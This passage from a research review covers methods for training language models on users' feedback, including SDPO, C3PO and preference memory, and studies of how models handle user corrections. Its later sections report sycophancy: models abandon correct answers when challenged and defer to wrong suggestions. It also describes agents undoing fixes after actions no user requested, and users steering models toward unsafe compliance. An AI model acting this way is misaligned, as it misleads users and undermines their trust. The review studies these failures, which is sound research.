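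The researchers also built a version in which the model they were training wrote both answers, one with the preference in its instructions and one without. Only about half of the smaller models' preferred answers matched what the user wanted, compared with more than 70% of GPT-4's, so the researchers discarded the pairs whose preferred answer didn't match. Because some users want harmful content, they also told the models that every preferred answer should be safe.

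They fine-tuned three small open models, Phi 3, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2, on the preferred answers and then applied DPO to the pairs. The models' scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 9.7 points on average across both versions of the data. In this benchmark, a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score is adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

Most of that gain didn't depend on users' feedback. The researchers ran the same training on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset in which GPT-4 picked the best of several new answers to each prompt, and the average gain was 8.0 points. In the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback, the preferred answers also came from a stronger model than many of the rejected ones did, so a trained model may have learned to write more like GPT-4 in general.

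### Rewriting without a stronger model

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, removed this advantage in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* by having the model under training, Llama 3.1 8B, write both answers. They first sorted the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests within a conversation, 27% retried an earlier request with some feedback, and only 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

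For each of these retries, Llama revised its earlier answer to fit the feedback, and DPO trained it to prefer the revision. The prompt also contained a profile of the user's tastes, which a language model had summarised from that user's other conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's. The users had been commenting on ChatGPT's answers, so some of their comments may not fit Llama's.

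A second method uses requests that received no feedback. Llama generates 64 answers to each, a reward model scores them against the user's profile, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval and on a test of how well answers suit particular users. In the second test, a judge model received a user's earlier conversations and compared each answer with ChatGPT's original answer.

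| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | User test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| Pairs with answers rewritten from scratch | 34.7% | 46.3% |
| Pairs with answers rewritten to fit the feedback | 35.2% | 52.0% |
| Pairs chosen by a general reward model | 77.0% | 47.9% |
| Pairs chosen by a reward model that saw the user's profile | 77.9% | 51.3% |

The feedback added 5.7 points on the user test but only half a point on AlpacaEval, where the judge has no information about the user. The very high AlpacaEval scores come from using the reward model to choose among 64 answers, and users' messages contributed almost nothing to them.

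The method also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues used the reward model to select which complaints to train on, discarding every rewrite that it scored below the original answer, and then removed other low-quality pairs. The rewriting method gained more than 20 points on the user test with these filters, but only 2.5 without them.

The researchers also simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematics solutions without correcting them, for example by saying that step 3 seemed wrong. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They compared the trained model only with the model before this training, so the gain doesn't show whether the comments helped more than asking for a fresh solution would have.

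### Self-distillation from the next message

Both methods need a model to write new answers and a filter to reject the bad ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) instead trains directly on the logged answers, using SDPO with the user's next message as feedback.

In their example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies, "YES, water is wet." The user answers, "I said YES or NO only." With that message in the prompt, the words after "YES" become less likely, so training discourages them.

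The effect of a user's message depends on how the prompt presents it. The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues treats the message as a description of the answer, so a complaint about wordiness would make a wordy answer more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues present the message as guidance for the answer, which makes a wordy answer less likely. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the change in an answer's log probability equals the value that the user who wrote the message places on the answer, minus a normalising term. Training would then serve that user, whether or not other users want the same thing.

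SDPO doesn't need a detector for complaints, because a next message unrelated to the answer should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers looked at 24 examples with Qwen3-8B. When a user who had asked for an email followed up with "What is 27*4?", the changes were close to zero throughout the email. A request for a more formal version strongly lowered the probability of words such as "Hey" and "Quick". These examples were chosen as illustrations, but they suggest that SDPO may be less prone to the error GPT-5.1 made when it apparently mistook a change of subject for a complaint.

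The researchers tested the method on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which supplied about 50,000 answers that were followed by another message. They then repeated the experiment with the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before training | WildFeedback conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
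| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, mostly mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Every score rose with the selected conversations, which is encouraging because the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the users were complaining about those models' mistakes. But the gains are small. The 1.1 points on IFEval amount to about six of its 541 prompts. Random conversations gave smaller gains on three benchmarks and slight losses on two, so selecting conversations with feedback helps, though the method doesn't strictly need it.

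Results varied between models. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the mathematics and coding prompts. Two Olmo3 models gained less than two points on every benchmark. The researchers attributed this to the limit already seen with SDPO, that a model has to understand the feedback to learn from it.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from imitating those answers. It's still unclear how much of the gains came from the content of the users' messages, because merely adding text to the prompt also shifts a model's predictions. Training on messages from unrelated conversations, the kind of control that Robert and Qader recommend, would help separate the two effects.

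### Adapting to one user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also updated a model, Qwen3-4B, after each message from a single user. They used another language model, Qwen3-8B, to simulate a user who prefers short, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and to judge the results. The trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. It did at least as well as the original model given a full description of the user's tastes in its prompt.

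When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. In another experiment, a simulated user introduced three compatible preferences, one every 500 interactions. Qwen3-8B learned each without losing the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, played both the user and the judge.

The simulated users were far more consistent than real ones, who change the subject, contradict themselves and often say nothing. The model that expressed each preference also decided whether the trained model had satisfied it. Storing individual tastes in the weights would also require a separate copy of the model, or a separate add-on, for each person.

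Personalisation also gives more influence to users with bad intentions. The researchers warn that such a user could steer the model towards unsafe behaviour over many conversations, and that SDPO can't distinguish messages meant to do this from honest feedback. They suggest putting principles for interpreting feedback into the prompt that contains the user's message.

### Evidence that the complaint adds little

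These results don't show whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from a second attempt at the request. Liu and colleagues at New York University tested this directly in 2025. They took requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M whose answers had drawn a complaint, and had GPT-4o mini write one set of new answers from the request alone and another from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind.

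They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers to both. The table shows average scores over five training runs.

| Model and source of requests | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
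|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, the complaints helped in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, they hurt in all four, and Vicuna ended up slightly worse than before any training (26.0). Training on new answers to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well on WildBench as training on answers to requests that had drawn a complaint.

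The researchers suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. For instance, a user might ask for a summary of a post about rent, then complain that it should have been a letter to the agent. The rewritten answer is a letter, so the training example pairs a request for a summary with a letter.

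Liu and colleagues also found that, in both collections, the messages that led up to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users, particularly in LMSYS-Chat-1M, were trying to get models to break their rules and praised them for complying. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would teach it to comply with such requests.

### The reply: the judges miss the fix

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints help models fix mistakes, but that the judge models used in evaluations often fail to recognise the fixes.

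The researchers first tested this on planted mistakes. They had Gemini 3 Flash introduce four kinds of error, one at a time, into 500 answers by OpenAI's o3 to difficult prompts. It swapped a cause and its effect, left out an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. For each error, it also wrote a short complaint with instructions for fixing it. The researchers then used 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

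Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the faulty answers twice, once with the complaint and once without it. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the complaint and judged whether a revision had resolved it. In another, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the revision made with the complaint resolved it and the other revision did not.

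| Complaints and model | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with the complaint | Judge preferred the only revision that resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

More specific complaints helped more, as feedback theory would predict. With planted errors, a bare statement that the answer was wrong raised the success rate by about 3 points for the larger model and about 10 for the smaller one. A full correction raised it by about 9 and 32 points, respectively.

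When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in its planted errors, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. Two revised answers differ in many ways, however. Revisions made without the complaint contained more changes of style and fewer of substance than revisions made with it, and the judge seems to have rewarded the style. Even when the researchers polished an answer first and then revised it to fit the complaint, the judge tended to prefer one that had simply been polished twice.

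Judges also did worse on errors that models couldn't find by themselves. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision made with the user's complaint was correct. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without the complaint, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint. The researchers conclude that users' complaints contain information that models lack, and that a judge lacking the same information can't recognize that a revision is better for using it.

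*WildFeedback* contains earlier evidence for this view. GPT-4 didn't reliably prefer the answers written to suit a user until the researchers gave it a checklist of what that user wanted.

### How well the reply holds up

The planted errors provide the strongest evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, and human annotators largely agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro about which revisions fixed it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). For 205 errors that Gemini 3 Flash could fix only when given the complaint, the judge preferred the faulty revision 39.0% of the time and called a tie 6.3% of the time. Judges can therefore miss real corrections, at least when the error is a small detail in a long technical answer.

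The evidence from real complaints is much weaker. On 63 such examples, human annotators and the same judge agreed about which revisions resolved the complaint with a kappa of only 0.24. If both had marked 75% of the revisions as resolved, that kappa would mean they agreed on 71.5% of them, compared with 62.5% expected by chance.

Each case in the table's last column depends on two of these uncertain verdicts, one for each revision, and a mistake in either can wrongly place a case there. When the judge then prefers the other revision, it may have missed a fix, or there may have been no fix. So the figures of 34% and 54% don't show how often judges go wrong on real feedback. The researchers call their measure an approximation, because a complaint without a correction doesn't give enough information to verify a revision. They also had no human check on the judge's preferences, because they found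 it too difficult for people to compare the long revised answers directly.

Judging a revision with the complaint in view mainly tests whether it did what one user asked, while comparing answers without the complaint tests which one looks better to a judge who has seen only the earlier conversation. The results can differ without either being wrong. If a tenant complains that a summary is too formal, a casual version resolves her complaint but may not be the better summary.

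Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such cases by having Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It kept only 47.9% of the complaints, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore applies only to the roughly half of complaints that seemed valid for all users. Liu and colleagues didn't use such a filter, so more than half of their training examples may have reflected only one person's wishes. That could explain their poor results on WildBench even if the judges were right.

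Judges' inability to see the complaint also can't explain everything Liu and colleagues found. In one test, before any training, they used a reward model to compare new answers written with the complaint to new answers written without it. The model preferred the answers written with the complaint 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, and 48% of the time, no better than chance, when it was. The increase supports the argument that judges undervalue feedback they can't see, but even with the complaint, the model didn't favor the answers that were written with it.

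The newer study also didn't train any models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers one at a time and expect their findings to carry over to training. But on a benchmark, a trained model answers new questions that nobody has complained about, so there is no requested fix for the judge to overlook. The judge's preference for style could still lower the scores if answers written with the complaint in view are less polished and the trained model copies their style. It is less clear that this would explain Mistral's 20-point drop with the WildChat requests.

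In Jin and colleagues' results, the content of users' feedback made a clear difference when the judge had information about the user and almost none when it didn't. General judges may overlook what users care about, or what one user cares about may not make answers better for others. Their human study doesn't show which explanation is right, because participants compared the trained models only with the untrained one. None of these studies asked the people who had complained to choose between an answer rewritten to fit their complaint and a fresh one.

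## Comments applied too widely

A fair complaint can still do harm if a system applies it to the wrong requests. One risk is applying one person's taste to everybody. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only about half of users' complaints as valid for all users. A comment's scope is also often unclear even for the person who made it.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The comment covers an email asking the boss for a day off, but it's unclear whether it also covers a text message to the boss, an email to a client with the boss copied, or an email to the boss's own manager. The user probably doesn't want to avoid emojis everywhere, since she would then have had no reason to mention her boss. Beyond that, the assistant has to guess why she said it. The rule should extend to the client and the manager if she wants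 to seem formal, but not if her boss simply hates emojis.

Many comments don't include a condition for when they apply. If the rent comment is equally likely to apply to one post, every dispute or every summary, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of uncertainty remain about its scope. Engineers who train on the comment still decide its scope when they choose the training prompts.

### A hundred comments with conditions

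Stephan and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 50 comments and used GPT-4 to generate another 50. Each comment names the situations it applies to. Some are ordinary ("Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared") and others are deliberately odd ("When talking about cars, speak like a pirate"). For each comment, they tested a model on three kinds of prompts. The table shows the three kinds for a comment that asks for only code in answers to specific Python coding questions.

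| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | Reply with code only |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as before |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as before |

Near-scope prompts are the hardest because they share words or a subject with the comment.

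The researchers compared the adapted model's answer to each prompt with the original model's. They scored the difference from −1 (the new answer follows the comment much worse) to 1 (much better), with 0 meaning no difference. They used simple rules to score answers for 14 of the comments, such as those about length or particular words. GPT-4 scored the rest on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to the same range.

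The adherence score, S_in, is the average score over in-scope prompts, ideally 1. The unwanted change, S_out, is the average absolute score over out-of-scope prompts, ideally 0. For example, if four out-of-scope prompts score 1, 0, 0 and −1, their ordinary average is 0, but S_out is 0.5 because two of the four answers changed.

### Changing the model only where the comment applies

The researchers' method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), builds its training data from the comment alone.

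1. GPT-4 lists categories slightly broader than the comment's topic. For a comment about direct messages on social media, one category might be complimenting a friend.
2. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for every category. The researchers draw out-of-scope prompts from a public dataset.
3. The model being adapted answers all the prompts without seeing the comment.
4. For in-scope prompts only, the same model revises its answers to follow the comment.
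5. Engineers train the model to prefer the revised answers in scope and to reproduce its own earlier answers everywhere else.

The loss has one term for each kind of prompt:

loss = L_DPO(in-scope pairs) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope answers) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope answers)

L_DPO is the DPO loss with the revised answer as the preferred one, and L_SFT is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The researchers set λ₁ to 0.2 and λ₂ to 0.1. Both had to be above zero, and raising λ₂ further made the model follow the comment much less.

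Without the last two terms, the training data would contain only prompts to which the comment applies, so nothing in it would show the model where to stop. DPO also exaggerates the change. Let π⁻ be the original model and π⁺ the same model when it revises an answer to fit the comment. Stephan and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for such pairs is

π*(y | x) ∝ π⁻(y | x) × ( π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

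If β is 1, this is π⁺. The researchers used a β of 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose the original model puts an emoji in 50% of its emails and the revising model in 40%. The ratios are 0.8 with an emoji and 1.2 without, and their tenth powers are about 0.11 and 6.2. The ideal policy then uses an emoji in only 1.7% of emails, so a slight tendency in the revisions becomes almost a fixed rule. Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes in the same direction.

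### What the six methods achieved

The researchers compared C3PO with five alternatives on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The prompting methods kept the comment in the prompt, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant. Distillation means supervised fine-tuning on the revised answers, much as in ILF.

| Method | Adherence in scope (S_in) | Unwanted change outside (S_out) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
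| Prompting | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Prompting, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| Distillation, plus old answers outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

Prompting made the model follow the comments best, but it caused more unwanted change than any other method except DPO alone. C3PO caused 70% less unwanted change than prompting, though the model followed the comments somewhat less well. Having the model reason first and training it on old answers also reduced the unwanted change, but both made it ignore more of the comments it should have followed.

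One comment asked for a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic. The researchers then gave each model a related request that the comment did not cover, which was to discuss the development of a chatbot for health insurance. The distilled model and the DPO model wrote lists of questions and answers. The prompted model wrote an ordinary report but inserted a section about brochures in question-and-answer format. The C3PO model wrote numbered steps, as the original model had.

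### What the combined score hides

The combined score is

S_overall = ( S_in + (1 − S_out) ) / 2

C3PO's average score is (0.563 + 0.850) / 2 = 0.7065. A model that kept all its old answers would score (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. DPO alone therefore did worse than making no change, and prompting did only slightly better.

The formula also gives equal weight to in-scope and out-of-scope prompts, although a comment about emails to one person applies to very few requests. Suppose a share p of a user's requests is in scope, and unwanted change does as much harm as adherence does good. C3PO's net benefit is then p × 0.563 − (1 − p) × 0.150, which is positive only if p is above 21%. For prompting, the threshold is 43%. The real thresholds are probably lower, because half of the prompts used to measure S_out are difficult near-scope ones that would be rarer in ordinary use. Some of the measured change may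 also be due to chance, since even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Neither score measures whether the answers are good. In the chatbot example, the DPO model kept repeating variations on how the chatbot "handles" things, such as user engagement and user integration. In the C3PO model's brochure for the clinic, the first answer broke off at "These programs include:" and the next question followed. GPT-4 judged which answer implemented the comment better, so a flaw like that might not lower a model's score.

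GPT-4 also decided what counted as in scope. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so the results show how well the model learned GPT-4's judgments of scope and would not reveal errors in them. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write prompts that fell clearly inside or clearly outside the comment's topic, which leaves out borderline cases like the email to the boss's manager. Every comment stated when it applied, so the study doesn't test whether a model can infer an unstated scope.

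Users accumulate many comments, and Stephan and colleagues tested combining them on a small scale. They trained a separate small set of extra weights for each of 20 comments, then added the sets together in pairs. The combined models followed both comments about as well as the separate models did, and their behavior outside the comments' scope changed no more. The test covered only ten pairs, so it doesn't establish whether this would work for fifty comments at once, especially if some conflicted.

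### Keeping the condition separate

Another remedy is to store the condition for applying a correction as readable text. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) describes corrections of the form "if c, then q", such as "if the email is to my boss, then use no emojis". The system applies the instruction only to inputs that it judges meet the condition. On two tasks, one to seven of these patches worked at least as well as fine-tuning on up to 100 examples. If a condition turns out to be too broad, a developer can change it without retraining the model, but someone still has to state the condition.

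In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow a restriction given in its prompt. In their "Pink Elephant Problem", the model has to avoid one named subject and discuss a preferred alternative. They used Constitutional AI's critiques and revisions but skipped the ranking of replies, training directly on the revisions with DPO. Their 13-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed the standard chat model of the same size and did as well as GPT-4 on their test set. Because the restriction applies only while it is in the prompt, it can't affect other people's conversations as a rule stored in the weights can. However, the test covers only one kind of instruction.

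### Remembered preferences in newer models

Many assistants now save users' preferences as notes and add them to later prompts. These notes are like the comments in Stephan and colleagues' prompting test, except that they can stay in the prompt for months. Researchers have since tested much stronger models on such notes, and the models still often apply them too widely.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models notes about users' style preferences, such as jokes, emojis or a nickname, and had them write to people such as tax officials and bank loan officers. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each letter. One model opened a document about a legal dispute with "CLASSROOM UPDATE: Good morning, class!" because the user liked a school newsletter format.

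GPT-5.2 did best, applying 87% of the suitable preferences but also 41% of the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the suitable ones and 86% of the unsuitable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Every model could recall the preferences perfectly, so they erred in deciding when to use them. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made it apply more of both kinds.

When Yoon and colleagues told the models to leave out preferences that didn't suit the task, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of unsuitable use fell from 86% to 13%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 53% to 14%. Their use of suitable preferences fell by less than four percentage points. The clearer prompt removed most of the problem for formal letters, though Yoon and colleagues stress that it didn't remove all of it.

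Instructions helped less when a preference was related to the subject but not to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that recommends fast tracks for falling asleep because the user likes music with a strong rhythm. The researchers prompted models to judge whether each preference mattered. When a preference should have been ignored, people were correct 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28% and GPT-5 12%. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people dismissed all of them 75% of the time and GPT-5 never did.

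Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Four models are too few to establish this, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, at 6%.

Memory software adds to the problem by retrieving notes that have nothing to do with the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored models on whether they kept personal details out of answers to unrelated questions. GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple search through past conversations and 38.0 with one of the more elaborate memory systems. The models also placed more than twice as much attention (the internal weight given to parts of the input) on each token of the retrieved notes as on each token of the question.

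### The same request in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), the most recent and most demanding test, covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and six other current models. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request are the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation of each pair. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation she has plenty of credit, and in the other she has only enough for coffee from a self-service urn.

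The models first chose among four prepared replies and later wrote their own. The table shows four of the eight models, and the others fell within the same ranges. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
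| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

When the customer was short of credit, Claude Opus 5 chose the prepared reply that recommended the cheaper coffee. But when it wrote its own reply, it told her to skip the urn, put off the coffee and visit another shop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepared replies help because they explicitly offer the option of setting her preference aside.

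A stricter prompt reduced how often GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both answers from 71.0% to 54.0%, but raised its share of suitable pairs to only 26.8%. Prompting worked better in the formal letters, probably because most people agree that jokes don't belong in a letter to a tax official, whereas the coffee case takes more judgement.

The very low scores for written answers may exaggerate the problem. A person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait, as Claude Opus 5 suggested. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the answers, counting even implicit reliance on the preference as use. Lu and colleagues also discarded pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities without choosing, although a user might find such an answer helpful. Still, when they removed the notes containing the preferences, the models' answers rarely matched those preferences,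 so the notes clearly caused most of the behaviour.

All these tests put the preference in the prompt. They show that models still apply it too widely, but they don't test whether today's larger models would do the same after training on a comment, as Mistral did in Stephan and colleagues' experiments.

### Inferring scope from what the user didn't say

Feng and colleagues propose a remedy based on how people phrase requests. Given a stored preference m and a request q, their method estimates the user's intent i from

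P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The first factor is how likely someone with that preference and intent would be to phrase the request this way. The second is how likely someone with that preference is to have that intent. Suppose a fan of rhythmic music writes, "Find me something to fall asleep to." Before considering the wording, the assistant might give a 60% chance that she wants rhythmic music and 40% that she wants something calm. If she wanted rhythmic music at bedtime, she would probably have mentioned it, so the chance of this wording might be 5%, compared with 50% if she wanted calm music. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.03 for rhythmic music and 0.20 for calm music, which makes calm music 87% likely.

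The method raised the models' accuracy at recognising intent by about 35% and resolved about 80% of the bad cases the researchers had observed in a large commercial assistant. It resembles the pragmatic learner of Sumers and colleagues, which also drew conclusions from what a teacher left out. A user can limit how widely a comment applies more directly by stating exceptions, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of whether an assistant respects them.

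### Corrections that fail to carry over

A model can also apply a correction too narrowly, fixing one answer but making the same mistake in the next. The evidence for this comes mostly from AI agents that repair their own mistakes, not from users' comments.

In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent saves a lesson after each repair. When it met the same task again, 76.9% of its repairs still worked, and 67.3% still worked at the third encounter. For the base agent, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%, which suggests that many of its first repairs were lucky. The agents only had to repeat the same task, which is easier than recognising the same fault in a different one.

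A lesson from one mistake seems harder to apply to a different kind of mistake than to another of the same kind. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type within the same task, but from only 47.5% of errors of other types. This doesn't prove they learned from the first recovery, because some types of error may be easier to fix every time.

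*SecondChance* (2026) found that agents sometimes undo corrections. Agents working with a plan for the repair later reversed their own correction in 13 of 84 runs on one benchmark, 4 of 58 on another and 1 of 26 on a third. When the researchers fixed the mistake for them, agents still undid the fix in 20 of 180 runs. Ten of the 13 reversals on the first benchmark came from open-weight models, and all ten followed actions that the user had not requested.

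A comment can also help with other cases even if it doesn't correct the error it was written about. *Verb-ICL* (2026) tests this on tasks in which a model turns text into structured data. GPT-4.1 wrote feedback on the model's individual errors, and the researchers put this feedback in the prompt for new inputs. Only a small fraction of the feedback corrected the original error, but using all of it worked better than using only that fraction in 10 of 12 settings. Methods such as MulFeRL, which train on a comment only if it leads to a correct second attempt at the same problem, may therefore be discarding comments that would help with other problems.

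## Mistaken comments and the pull to please

Some comments are wrong. Suppose a reader had responded to the rent summary with "No, the landlord refused," although the post says he agreed by email. A model that accepts every correction would add this error to its summary, and training on the exchange could spread it to other users. A model that rejects every correction would avoid the error but would also have ignored the fair complaint that it had left out the landlord's agreement. Both comments contradict the model in much the same tone, so it has to judge which one is likely to be true.

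### How far an objection should move a model

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer and a user writes "That's wrong." The new odds that the answer is right are

new odds = old odds × P(objection | answer right) / P(objection | answer wrong)

The model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its answer is right. If the user is twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, an objection lowers the odds to 9 to 2, or 82%. The model should keep its answer and sound a little less certain. If the user is a specialist who is 20 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, an objection lowers the odds to 9 to 20, or 31%, and the model should change its answer.

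| User | Objects to right answers | Objects to wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than guessing | 30% | 60% | 82% |
| Specialist | 4% | 80% | 31% |
| Objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 90% |

If a user objects to every answer, the objections are no evidence that any particular answer is wrong. Researchers simulate such a user when they send "Are you sure?" after every answer. The message may still prompt a model to rework the problem.

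Repeating an objection shouldn't count as new evidence either. If the model treated each repetition by the first user as independent, its odds would fall to 9 to 4, then 9 to 8, then 9 to 16. It would side with her on her fourth attempt, even though she had given no reason.

The same calculation shows why complaints about a good model are often mistaken. Only 18% of the first user's objections are justified when the model is right 90% of the time, compared with 57% if it were right only 60% of the time. As models improve, a growing share of complaints will be wrong unless users also become better judges.

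### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2023

Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants for it: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked a question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and asked for a final answer. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, apologised when challenged, and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

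The assistants also deferred to users in their first answers. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also commented more positively on poems and arguments if the user said they had written the text or liked it. All five models are now old, but researchers have since found the same behaviour in newer ones.

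### Giving up right answers

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced when the behaviour appears during training. They tested 13 snapshots from five families of open models, from the base model to the released assistant. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, a script sent a bare objection or named a wrong alternative. They sorted the questions into fifths by how strongly the model had favoured the right answer.

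The base models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection. The released assistants gave up more than half of their most loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. Objections that named an alternative changed more answers, and the assistants adopted the alternative on 61% to 100% of questions. With a named alternative, OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, and the released Mistral and Llama 3.1 models gave up nearly all of theirs. For these models, the 90% in the Bayes example would barely have mattered. Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

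Yao and colleagues read only the letter the model chose, without letting it reason first. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows that reasoning first can change the result. Lee gave models exam questions from MMLU or school science questions from ARC, followed up with a scripted "Are you sure?", and let them write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer.

| Model and questions | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
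|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

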